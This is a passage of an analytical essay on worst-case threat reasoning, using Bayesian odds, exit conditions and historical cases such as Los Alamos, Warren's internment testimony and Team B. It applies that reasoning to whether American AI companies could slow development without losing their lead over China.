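A physicist on the other side can give the same reply. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses an imaginary company that makes digital emulations of human brains. The company defends mistreating one of them, Emma, partly by pointing to its competitors. If every company reasons this way, together they create the competition that each fears. The paper puts a special burden on whichever company is ahead, because that company is best placed not to start a race.

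### When doubt is convenient

A worker bears only a tiny share of the public good and harm, but receives all of the salary, status and pleasure of solving a hard problem. For a worker responsible for a thousandth of the programme, the regrets were 0.019 and 0.001. If staying also brings a private benefit worth 0.0005 on the same scale, the probability of the threat above which the worker should stay falls from 5 to 2.5 percent. If the benefit is worth 0.001, that threshold falls to zero, and the worker would stay however unlikely the threat. The same benefit would have almost no effect on a decision about the whole programme.

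Few people would defend staying on those grounds, but they rarely have to, because nobody can show whether the chance that a rival is close is 3 percent or 6. A worker who would stay only if the chance were above 5 percent can settle on 6 without lying. Coxon described something like this among AI researchers. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that it sometimes felt as if there was "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. That is one person's impression after four months at Anthropic, and he said he had not seen the company compromise on safety to beat a competitor.

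Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still holds shares in OpenAI. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public, so people who stay may have a great deal to gain. Giving up money is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right about the risks. Two Anthropic employees who stayed publicly agreed with him, and it would be unfair to assume that they stayed for the money.

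The physicists who stayed at Los Alamos to see the theory tested did not need doubt about Germany as a reason to stay. Rotblat told his National Security Archive interviewer that scientists became "almost addicted" to making nuclear weapons during the later arms race. Rotblat did rely on doubt about Germany, but he was unhappy in the work, so convenience explains his staying less well than it might explain another person's.

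Motives can also favour leaving. Rotblat had lost touch with his wife in Poland, and CERN Courier describes his departure as far more complicated than the familiar moral story. A worker who is tired, homesick or at odds with a manager may find it convenient to believe that the rival is far behind. Someone with nothing to gain either way is better placed to judge the evidence, but secrecy made such a person hard to find in 1944.

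Curiosity also affects when people ask the question. The colleagues who put off debating the bomb's use until after the test left themselves little time, because the test took place on 16 July 1945 and the bomb fell on Hiroshima three weeks later.

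## Whether any evidence could end the argument

Rotblat left Los Alamos once he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project. Someone who dreaded a German bomb more than he did would have wanted stronger evidence. Whether any evidence could satisfy someone who dreaded it enough depends on how quickly evidence lowers the probability of a German bomb, and on whether anything stops that probability from falling further.

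### Updating by odds

The arithmetic is easy to follow in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1, and 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability, the new odds after a report are the old odds multiplied by the probability of getting that report if the threat is real, divided by the probability of getting it if there is no threat.

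Suppose the odds that a rival has a serious weapons programme are even, and an agent reports finding no sign of one. Agents make mistakes, so suppose also that such a report has a 20 percent chance of arriving if the programme exists and an 80 percent chance if it does not. The report then divides the odds by four, to 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20 percent. Each further report of the same kind divides the odds by four again, so the probability is about 6 percent after two reports, about 1.5 percent after three and just under 0.1 percent after five. An alarming report would multiply the odds by four, cancelling one reassuring report.

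Three reports are therefore enough for someone with an action threshold of 5 percent. Five are enough for someone with a threshold of 0.1 percent, who thinks that underestimating the rival would be 999 times as bad as overestimating it. Ten are enough for someone who thinks it would be a million times as bad. Each report divides the odds by four, so making the stakes a thousand times larger requires only five more reports, and a very low threshold does not by itself justify staying in the programme for ever.

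The reports have to be independent, meaning that a mistake in one does not make a mistake in another more likely. Reports from three agents who all heard the same defector count as one. Szilard's and Compton's warnings of a German chain reaction in 1942 very likely count as one too.

### When one deception could fool every source

Now suppose that, if the rival has a programme, there is a 1 percent chance that the programme is hidden so well that every source would report exactly the same thing as if it did not exist. The table compares this with the earlier calculation.

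| Reassuring reports | Probability of a programme, if all errors are independent | Probability, with a 1% chance of perfect concealment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.098% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 0.99% |

The third report still takes the probability below 5 percent. But further reports can never take it below about 0.99 percent, because they are no evidence against perfect concealment. Someone with a threshold of 0.1 percent would therefore keep working however many reports arrived.

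The lowest odds that evidence of this kind can reach are the starting odds multiplied by the chance of perfect concealment. The argument for continuing becomes permanent when

starting odds × chance of perfect concealment × error-cost ratio > 1.

The argument can end only if the starting odds, multiplied by the chance of concealment and by the ratio, come to less than 1. With even starting odds and a 1 percent chance of concealment, the product is 0.19 for a ratio of 19 to 1, so the argument can end. For a ratio of 999 to 1 it is about 10, so the argument cannot end. The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. Someone who began by giving the programme a 1 in 20 chance would get a product of about 0.5 even at 999 to 1, and could eventually stop.

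Assigning a 1 percent chance to perfect concealment is not paranoid, because one government can control everything that another learns through a particular channel, as the FBI did with its radio station and its double agent.

A rival that can deceive every agent would find it much harder to control every channel of evidence. Suppose inspectors visit the rival's factories, and a deception that had fooled all the agents would have only a 1 in 20 chance of fooling the inspectors too. If the inspectors find nothing, the lowest reachable probability falls from about 1 percent to about 0.05 percent, which is below even a 0.1 percent threshold. Ten more reports from agents would not have lowered that limit.

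The probability that a hidden programme exists can also fall with time, because sooner or later the rival would test the weapon, threaten to use it, or lose a scientist who knew about it. If a hidden programme had a 1 in 5 chance of coming to light each year, eleven years without discovery would lower the probability from 1 percent to just under 0.1 percent. The argument can last for ever only if the rival keeps the programme hidden from every kind of source.

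### Demanding proof of a negative

People can also make the argument permanent without any such calculation, for example by insisting, as Groves did, on proof that the rival has no programme. Bayes' rule never reduces positive odds to zero, so requiring certainty in effect sets the threshold at zero.

Suppose there is an even chance that a rival has one secret plant, which could be at any of 100 sites. If inspectors search 99 of them and find nothing, the probability falls to about 1 percent. Someone who still refuses to stop the programme until the last site is searched would stop only at a probability below 1 percent. That may be reasonable, but they should state that threshold and defend the judgement it implies, that stopping when the plant exists is at least 100 times as bad as continuing when it doesn't.

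It also helps to seek no stronger an intelligence judgement than the decision requires. *Dilemmas of Robustness, Opportuneness and Informativeness* (Ben-Haim, 2026) shows that, under fairly general conditions, the more informative a judgement is, the more easily later evidence can overturn it. "Germany has no atomic research" is more informative than "Germany cannot finish a bomb before the summer", but finding a single laboratory would refute it. In late 1944 the Allies needed only the second judgement, which was much easier to support.

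### Reading missing evidence as concealment

If a search could have found a rival's programme, finding nothing is evidence against the programme's existence. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the programme exists, and the search has an even chance of finding it if it does and never raises a false alarm. The search has a 10 percent chance of finding a programme, which would raise the probability that one exists to 100 percent. If it finds nothing, that probability falls to about 11 percent. The average of the two probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, is the original 20 percent.

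The average of the probabilities one might hold after a search, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the starting probability. Otherwise one could predict the effect of the search without carrying it out. So if finding something would raise the probability, finding nothing must lower it. The drop is small when the search was unlikely to detect a programme even if one existed. With only a 2 percent chance of detecting a real programme, an empty search lowers the probability from 20 percent to 19.7. Bush's hunt for unusual electricity use in Germany was a search of this kind. Fifty independent empty searches, each with a 2 percent chance of detection, would lower the probability from 20 percent to about 8.

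On 21 February 1942, eleven weeks after Pearl Harbor, a committee of the US House of Representatives met in San Francisco to hear evidence about removing people of Japanese descent from the West Coast. No one had reported any sabotage there. One witness was Earl Warren, the attorney general of California and later Chief Justice of the United States. According to the transcript, *National Defense Migration*, he told the committee that the lack of sabotage was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it convinced him that the enemy had timed its sabotage for a later date. The chairman agreed that the saboteurs would be fools to reveal their plans early.

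A lack of sabotage can make an organised plot more likely, but it can also make it more likely that there are no saboteurs. Suppose that before Pearl Harbor there was a 60 percent chance that California had no saboteurs, a 30 percent chance that it had scattered ones acting on their own, and a 10 percent chance that it had an organised group waiting for a signal. Suppose also that scattered saboteurs had only a 20 percent chance of doing nothing for eleven weeks, while an organised group was certain to keep quiet. After eleven quiet weeks, the chance of an organised group rises from 10 to 13 percent, and the chance of no saboteurs rises from 60 to 79 percent. On these figures, the quiet makes California look safer, and it is still six times as likely to have no saboteurs as to have an organised group.

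Warren treated other missing evidence the same way. He had asked roughly 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever given them information about disloyalty, and all said no. He found this almost unbelievable, since Germans and Italians often came forward. He did not consider that there might have been little to report. He also told the committee that officials had no way to establish whether a person of Japanese descent was loyal, so nobody under suspicion could clear themselves.

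Warren had some positive evidence too, chiefly maps that showed Japanese farms beside airfields, oil fields and aircraft factories. He conceded that many of the farmers were probably there by coincidence. When a congressman asked whether they might simply have been shrewd buyers of land, he said he doubted it but had no knowledge of the matter.

The government removed about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens, and held them in camps. In the 1980s a federal commission found no documented case of sabotage or espionage by any of the West Coast's Japanese residents. Warren wrote in his memoirs that he deeply regretted his part in the removal.

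### The Team B exercise

In the mid-1970s, several members of the American president's outside board of intelligence advisers thought the CIA was underestimating Soviet missiles and bombers. In August 1975 the board proposed that outside experts study the same secret data and write a rival assessment. William Colby, the CIA's director, doubted that an improvised group could do better than the agencies and put the idea off. The board tried again in 1976, and the new director, George Bush, approved it with the note "Let her fly!!"

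Two of the three outside teams studied technical questions, the accuracy of Soviet missiles and Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", studied Soviet aims. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led it, and its advisers included Paul Nitze, a former senior defence official. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that the organisers deliberately chose people with a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies held. The team had at most twelve weeks to determine whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates suggested.

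Team B mainly criticised CIA analysts for counting weapons and then assuming that Soviet leaders thought about them as Americans did, a mistake it called "mirror-imaging". Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide and assumed that Moscow agreed. Team B thought that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win such a war. Ten years later, Pipes (1986) defended this view in *Team B*, citing the Soviet Union's large civil defence programme and Soviet military journals, which treated nuclear weapons as the key to victory.

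The team also found real errors. In 1964 American analysts expected the Soviet long-range air force to cut its medium bombers and tankers from almost 900 to between 290 and 510 by 1970, but it still had 650 in 1976. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that mirror-imaging and some other faults the team identified still distort American assessments.

Team B's reasoning was weakest on submarines. American missile submarines were the part of the nuclear force the Soviet Union was least able to destroy, because it could not find them. The official estimate was that it had little chance of learning to do so in the next ten years. Team B noted that Soviet scientists had spent heavily on ways of detecting submarines without sound, for instance by their wakes or magnetic effects. Given this effort, the team found the absence of a working system "difficult to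 understand". It suggested that the Soviet Union might already have "deployed some operational non-acoustic systems" and would deploy more.

Seeing such a system would certainly have made the team more worried, so seeing none should have made it less worried. The team could fairly say the reduction should be small, since by its own account American analysts understood the technology poorly. Suppose there was a 20 percent chance that a large research effort had produced a working system, and a 30 percent chance that the Americans would have noticed one. Noticing nothing lowers the first probability to about 15 percent. The team was right that the probability was not zero, and right to object to a flat ten-year forecast of failure. But it explained the absence of a visible system by proposing a secret one, when the ordinary explanation was that the research had not yet succeeded.

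Anne Hessing Cahn, a former arms-control official, sued to get the team's papers released. She and the historian John Prados compared the team's claims with later events in articles reprinted in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Evaluation of the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Triad* (1994). Both were hostile to the exercise, but their comparisons are easy to follow.

| What Team B expected in 1976 | What happened |
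|---|---|
| Perhaps 500 Backfire bombers built by early 1984 | The Soviet Union had 235 in 1984 |
| Mobile equipment and anti-aircraft missiles could together make a significant defence against ballistic missiles | No such defence appeared |
| The needs of the civilian economy were unlikely to restrain Soviet strategic forces | Spending on military hardware of all kinds was almost flat from 1976 to 1981 |
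| Ways of detecting submarines without sound might already be in service | The Soviet navy did have wake detectors, but American missile submarines stayed very hard to find |

The team's last guess was partly right. According to the International Business Times, the Soviet navy developed a system for following submarines' wakes, and one of its submarines reportedly trailed an American one undetected for six days. But in 1993, after a long study of American nuclear forces, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, told the Senate that submerged missile submarines were "essentially invulnerable" and that it saw no technology in prospect that would change this. The team's method would have led it to the same guess even if no such system had existed.

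William Perry, the deputy defense secretary, told the same hearing that nobody in the early 1980s could have foreseen the changes Mikhail Gorbachev would bring. That is a fair defence of forecasts about the late 1980s, but not of the 1984 bomber figure or the team's warning that a threat might peak between 1980 and 1983, because both concern years before Gorbachev took power. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* argues that even a Soviet ability to destroy American missiles in their silos would probably have brought no political gains, because an attack was so uncertain and the rest of the American force so strong.

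The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) examined how the exercise was run and did not try to decide who was right about the Soviet Union. The committee considered outside review legitimate and found the two technical teams useful. But it concluded that the choice of members for the team on Soviet aims had settled the outcome in advance, and that the agencies had made things worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous experts. It rejected a press report that the exercise had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees". Senator Gary Hart added that worst-case analysis is valuable but should not be the mainstay of a national estimate, which ought to give the director's best judgement of what is likely to happen.

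### Moving the threshold and leaving out the cost

Someone can accept every reassuring report and still never stop, by lowering the threshold for continuing each time. Suppose a planner agrees at the start that underestimating the rival would be 19 times as bad as overestimating it, which gives a threshold of 5 percent. After three independent reports, the odds that the threat is real are 1 to 64, and the planner can justify continuing only by claiming that underestimating would be more than 64 times as bad. That figure quadruples with each further reassuring report, to 256 after four and 1,024 after five.

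New information about the weapon can justify revising the ratio. In 1942, for example, the Americans found that a bomb would be more powerful than expected, which was a good reason to fear a German one more. But if a planner raises the ratio after news about the rival, when nobody has learned anything new about the weapon, the planner is probably choosing the ratio to fit the conclusion.

Leaving out the harm of continuing has a similar effect, because if overestimating the rival does no harm, the threshold is zero and any doubt justifies continuing. Counting that harm can end an argument that would otherwise be permanent. In an earlier example, a programme with a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster as bad as the rival's monopoly had a threshold of about 2.1 percent. A 1 percent chance of perfect concealment is too small to keep justifying that programme, because the fourth reassuring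 report lowers the probability to 1.4 percent, and the planner should then stop.

Annual reviews can hide a programme's full cost by comparing one year's spending with the expected loss over many years. Suppose a programme costs 1 a year and would prevent a rival's monopoly that would cost 1,000. If the programme stopped, the rival would have a 1 percent chance of gaining that monopoly in the next 50 years, so the average loss from stopping is 10. Officials who compare that loss with this year's cost of 1 will renew the programme at each review. After 50 years they will have spent 50 to avoid an average loss of 10.

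### When better intelligence is worth more than further work

In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson said that the United States had spent $35 billion to $40 billion on space, and that satellite photographs alone would have been worth ten times as much. He said the photographs had shown how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and that Americans had been "building things that we didn't need to build". Lin quotes these remarks in *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace* to support the general point that analysts exaggerate threats most when they have little information. Intelligence can therefore save money both by lowering the estimate of the threat and by making it harder to assume the worst.

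The value of an investigation depends on the threshold for continuing and on how good the intelligence is. Suppose continuing needlessly would cause a loss of 1 and stopping wrongly a loss of 19, so the government should continue if the chance of a real threat is above 5 percent. If that chance is 10 percent, then without an investigation the government should continue, with an average regret of 0.9. Suppose an investigation would raise the alarm 90 percent of the time if the threat were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not. A reassuring result would lower the probability of a real threat to 1.2 percent, and the government would stop. An alarming result would raise it to 50 percent, and the government would continue. The average regret would fall to 0.28, so the investigation is worth 0.62.

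Suppose that spending the same money on the programme would avert a further loss of 2 if the threat were real. If the probability of a real threat is 10 percent, that spending is worth only 0.2 on average, so the government should pay for the investigation instead. The two are worth the same at about 19 percent, and above that further work on the programme is the better use of the money. Above about 32 percent, even a reassuring result would leave the probability over the threshold, so the investigation would not help the government decide whether to stop.

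The investigation would also be useless to a planner with a threshold of 0.1 percent. At a starting probability of 10 percent, a reassuring result leaves a 1.2 percent chance of a real threat, which is twelve times the threshold, so the planner would continue whatever the investigators found. An investigation could change this planner's mind only if it missed a real threat less than about 0.8 percent of the time. People with very low thresholds therefore need exceptionally reliable intelligence. They should be the strongest supporters of inspections and new kinds of sources, and it is a bad sign if they spend the money on expanding the programme instead.

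An investigation that reports after the programme has finished cannot reduce the programme's costs, though it may still affect whether anyone uses the weapon.

### Exit conditions, expiry dates and independent estimators

An exit condition is a finding, named in advance, that would lead a participant to stop work on the programme. It works best if the participant writes it down before the evidence arrives, when nobody knows which way the evidence will point and there is less temptation to move the threshold. It should specify a probability, the kinds of source that count, and who will judge. A government might commit to stopping if a particular panel, using at least two kinds of source, judged that the chance its rival could finish a weapon within three years had fallen below 2 percent.

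An individual worker can do the same less formally. A physicist might decide in advance to leave on learning that the enemy had no plant for making bomb material, and an engineer at an AI company might name the estimate of China's progress that would no longer justify staying. But a worker's employer often controls the evidence. Rotblat did not know what Groves knew about Germany, and a manager who knew Rotblat's condition for leaving could have withheld the news that met it. A worker's condition should therefore include a date after which the lack of any news counts as a reason to leave.

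Expiry dates are useful to governments because an exit condition may never be met if nobody is looking for the evidence it requires. If authority for a programme ends on a fixed date, its supporters have to make the case again with current evidence. The date should depend on when a real threat would have become visible. If analysts say that a rival will have a weapon in two years, the authority might last two and a half. If nothing has appeared by then, the analysts have to explain why, and they can't set a new date without accepting that the old one was wrong. Team B's warning about 1980 to 1983 was better than many others in this respect, because people could check its dates.

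Independent estimators judge the threat without having a stake in the programme. In 1978 the Senate committee recommended outside panels that represented a broad range of views, and estimates that openly stated disagreements and highlighted changes from earlier ones. It also said that policymakers should define the questions but not the answers. This is hard, Rovner (2008) explains in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, because leaders who have committed themselves to a controversial policy have a strong incentive to press intelligence agencies for public support. Once analysts have given it, they become attached to their conclusions and are slower to learn from new information.

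Team B was independent of the CIA but aligned with one side of the argument. A fairer version would have added a third team of people who thought the official estimate too alarming, and given it the same data and the same twelve weeks. That could have helped correct errors of judgement. But if all the teams relied on the same satellite photographs, one deception could fool them all, and the 1 percent limit in the earlier example would remain. Correcting errors in the evidence would require different sources.

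One can also check estimators by the direction of their mistakes. Opening the 1993 hearing, Senator John Glenn summarised the auditors' findings on American nuclear forces by saying that all the errors about performance and threats strengthened the case for buying more weapons. If an estimator is as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that ten independent errors will all be too high is about 1 in 1,000. A long run of errors in one direction is therefore good evidence of bias, whatever the estimator's motives.

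### Rivals that exploit the conditions

If a rival knows which finding would make a country stop its programme, it can try to stage that finding. Suppose the country has a 90 percent chance of finding an empty factory if the rival has no programme, and a 4.5 percent chance if it has one. If the country had put the chance of a rival programme at 20 percent, the finding lowers it to about 1.2 percent. But if a rival with a programme can stage the finding half the time, the finding lowers it only to about 12 percent.

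The objection is a good reason to choose conditions that are hard to fake. A rival can easily empty a building, but one that destroys its only plant for making bomb material, or lets inspectors choose which sites to visit, has given up much of what made it dangerous. A government can also publish the probability at which it will stop while keeping secret the sources it will rely on. Publishing something helps because a rival that is arming out of fear then knows what it could do to make the other side stop. The objection hardly applies to a single scientist, since a foreign government is unlikely to stage evidence to make one person resign.

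### How long a restart would take

A country that stops may be unable to restart in time. Its teams take other jobs, factories close, and skills that nobody wrote down are lost. This raises the regret from stopping wrongly and so lowers the threshold, by an amount that depends on how much warning the country would get. Suppose a rival would need six years to build a weapon, and the country would notice after two and need three to restart. It would lose little by stopping, because it would be ready a year before the rival. If the rival needed only three years and the country still noticed after two, its restart would finish two years too late.

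When the warning is too short to restart the programme in time, a country can make the restart faster by keeping a small team, its records and a stock of scarce materials. This costs money and carries some of the programme's dangers, so it needs its own threshold and review date. But it deals with most of the objection, so the objection supports keeping the ability to restart rather than the full programme.

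Continuing a programme can be as hard to reverse as stopping it, because weapon designs and a rival's new laboratories may both outlast the programme. The time it takes to restart is therefore a reason to be careful about when to stop, particularly if better evidence is coming. A planner who expects a decisive report within six months can reasonably keep the team together until it arrives, provided that the authority to continue expires soon afterwards.

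## The argument applied to China's AI

In 1944 the Allies did not know whether Germany had a serious bomb project, whereas China clearly has serious AI developers today. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others publish strong models that anyone can test. Many of these are open-weight, meaning that the developer releases the model's parameters so that others can run it. People disagree about how close these companies are to the best American systems, what China's leaders want from AI, and what a lead would allow them to do.

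The decision is also different, because few people in the American debate propose ending AI development. Most of the argument is about pacing, which means running research on the most advanced models below full speed while people keep using existing ones. In the threshold formula, "continuing" therefore means developing at full speed, and the worst case about China is a reason not to slow down.

### How far behind Chinese models are

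The best evidence comes from giving Chinese and American models the same tests. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost all of them, and solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and hacking tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match the scores of earlier American ones. Early in 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

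Most other estimates from 2026 put Chinese models between two and nine months behind American ones. In April, The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* gave a gap of two to three months, down from more than a year, while Yusuf Mahmood told a committee of the House of Representatives that people generally put it at about seven months. In June, The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reported that Chinese open models were three to six months behind, a gap DeepSeek had acknowledged when it released V4. A Mozilla report put the gap at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of American export controls on chips and a crackdown on copying from American models.

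The estimates differ partly because they compare different things. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight models with proprietary ones, whatever their country. Raschka calculated on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, while Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found that the difference in performance had "effectively closed". That finding is about scores, and two models can score similarly on a test that has become easy for both.

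Benchmarks can also overstate a model's ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and its results, taken at face value, suggested that no gap remained. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, argues that such results cannot settle whether the gap has closed until one decides what the benchmarks measure and why the gap matters. Companies can train models to do well on well-known tests, so results on new tests are a better guide.

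A gap in months doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. According to scaling01, the length of the software tasks AI models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model three months behind the leader can complete tasks about 60 percent as long as the leader can, and a model nine months behind can complete tasks about a fifth as long.

None of these figures covers unreleased models. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, so the American lead may be larger than the tests show. Chinese companies may also be holding some back. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, says they seem to be moving away from open models and keeping their best ones proprietary.

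### How far behind they would be if America slowed

All of these estimates describe a period in which American companies were developing at full speed and Chinese companies could learn from them. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that anyone considering a slowdown needs to know what the gap would become. They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, which come from China's own chips, talent and data, and US-derived ones. The US-derived ones include those gained through smuggled chips, espionage, the help that American models give Chinese researchers, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

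Suppose American models are seven months ahead, and American companies work at half speed for a year, making six months' progress. If Chinese companies make twelve months' progress, the lead shrinks to one month. But suppose only 60 percent of Chinese progress is homegrown, and the United States cuts off the rest. Chinese companies then make about seven months' progress, and the lead is still almost six months. If American companies stopped altogether for a year, China would be five months ahead in the first case and roughly level in the second.

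Distillation has a limit, because a company cannot copy a model that does not exist yet. *America First*, an essay on the mtslive Substack, raises the possibility that if Chinese progress depends on American models, the United States could slow down without any agreement. A speaker on a panel in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* agreed that distillation keeps a company behind the leaders, but added that this becomes less reassuring as models improve. Even if the gap stays at six to nine months, the trailing models eventually become dangerous.

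Computing power may matter more than the gap in months. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. A single leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. On that estimate, the American company could cut its research speed by nearly half and still keep up with the Chinese one. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years.

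These calculations have weak points. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that DeepSeek once came close to OpenAI with a fraction of the computing power, by using it more efficiently. Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. Parrack concedes that the American lead is close to an illusion if spies can steal a finished model, but sees this as another reason to slow down, because the companies need time to improve their security. On balance, the evidence suggests that the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead, though nobody has measured how much.

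### What China's leaders want

Anthropic sets out the evidence that China's aims are threatening. The Chinese government uses AI to censor speech and has used facial recognition and biometric data to control people in Xinjiang. It has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips, and its army has bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This is good evidence of how the government treats its own citizens and of its interest in military AI, but weaker evidence of whether it would use a lead in AI to dominate other countries, the outcome that matters most to the worst-case argument.

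Chinese military writers have their own worst-case fears. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University who studied dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, told Lawfare that these writers worry that China is behind and that the gap may be widening, though they hope to use AI to leapfrog the United States in the medium to long term. He also described difficulties in building several parts of an AI-enabled weapons system. An American arguing from the worst case could cite the hope of leapfrogging, though Bresnick's other findings support a more sceptical view.

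There is also evidence that China is trying to win a different contest. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* explains that Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of government policies such as AI+, which promotes the use of AI throughout the economy. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in 2024 that concern about AI safety had spread quickly among Chinese scientists and officials, but that it was unclear how much this would affect government action.

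In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down, and Beijing reacted badly. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry saw further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony". The foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while also wanting chip restrictions to hold it back. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer thinks the reaction probably reflects the state of relations between the two countries, and that Beijing's position may change when Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

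The two governments were talking by then. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had urged American officials to raise loss of control and pacing at a dialogue that month, and the White House later announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is modest evidence of either side's intentions. Inspecting each other's laboratories would provide far stronger evidence, but neither side has accepted that.

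### Who makes the argument, and in what form

In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic described two possible versions of 2028. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes in its export controls, its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and democracies have time to set rules for the technology. In the other, Chinese companies are only a few months behind, and China deploys AI faster and more cheaply. Anthropic mainly recommends tighter export controls, action against distillation, and more exports of American AI. It also warns that a close race would pressure companies to release models without proper safety measures. This is chiefly an argument for slowing China down, and it does not follow that American companies should develop at full speed.

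*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, goes further and argues that companies must slow down. Amodei proposes letting outside evaluators work inside each company, then coordination among democracies, then an agreement with China if one is possible. But *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that democracies can slow only by the amount of American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei writes that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger". Chinese projects would run the same risk of losing control, he argues, and if they avoided that, they could "militarily dominate democracies".

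Under this rule, the lead can be used up to make time for safety work. If American companies worked at half speed and China kept up its full pace without help, every two months of pacing would use up one month of lead. A nine-month lead would last 18 months and a two-month lead would last four. A planner who assumed the lowest estimate, to be safe, would allow less than a quarter as much time for safety work as one who assumed the highest.

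In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and gives this as one of three reasons against stopping altogether. Another is his belief that companies can build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Amodei's answer to worries about China, which is that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. By then Amodei was weighing one danger against the other, which a strict worst-case reasoner does not do.

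The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saying that a policy that delayed American models "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. At least in that sentence, he makes a worst-case argument with a threshold near zero, because he doesn't weigh the danger of faster development against the danger of delay. The article also quotes President Trump saying that "whoever wins AI wins", which is closer to the view that America must win whatever China does.

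Chinese engineers make a similar argument about themselves. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, expects AI to be as good as he is at his own speciality within a year. In a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he explains that if he slacked off, other companies' models would still develop and end his career anyway, so he has "no choice" but to join the arms race. His reasoning here is that he is replaceable, but he also sees the American companies as the dangerous rivals. He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI, and especially does not want Anthropic to control it.

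The same people have often feared both advanced AI and China's progress in it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, among the people WIRED linked to the American export controls of October 2022.

### What a lead would bring

The argument for full speed is strongest if a lost lead could never be recovered, because even a short delay might then lose it for good. Some of Anthropic's reasoning suggests this is possible. Anthropic expects an advantage in computing power to produce better methods and then a durable lead, as AI does more of the research on its successors. Yet it accepts in the same paper that the competition has no finish line. The Cipher Brief also sees no single threshold that gives anyone a permanent advantage.

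A country that fell behind could catch up only if its research moved faster than the leader's. Parrack estimates that, with equally good models, more computing power would make American research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research. At that rate, an American company three months behind would catch up in a little over three months. But if the Chinese leader's better models made its own research more than 1.9 times as fast, it would pull further ahead. AI now speeds up AI research, so this can't be ruled out. The same effect would also make a current American lead more secure.

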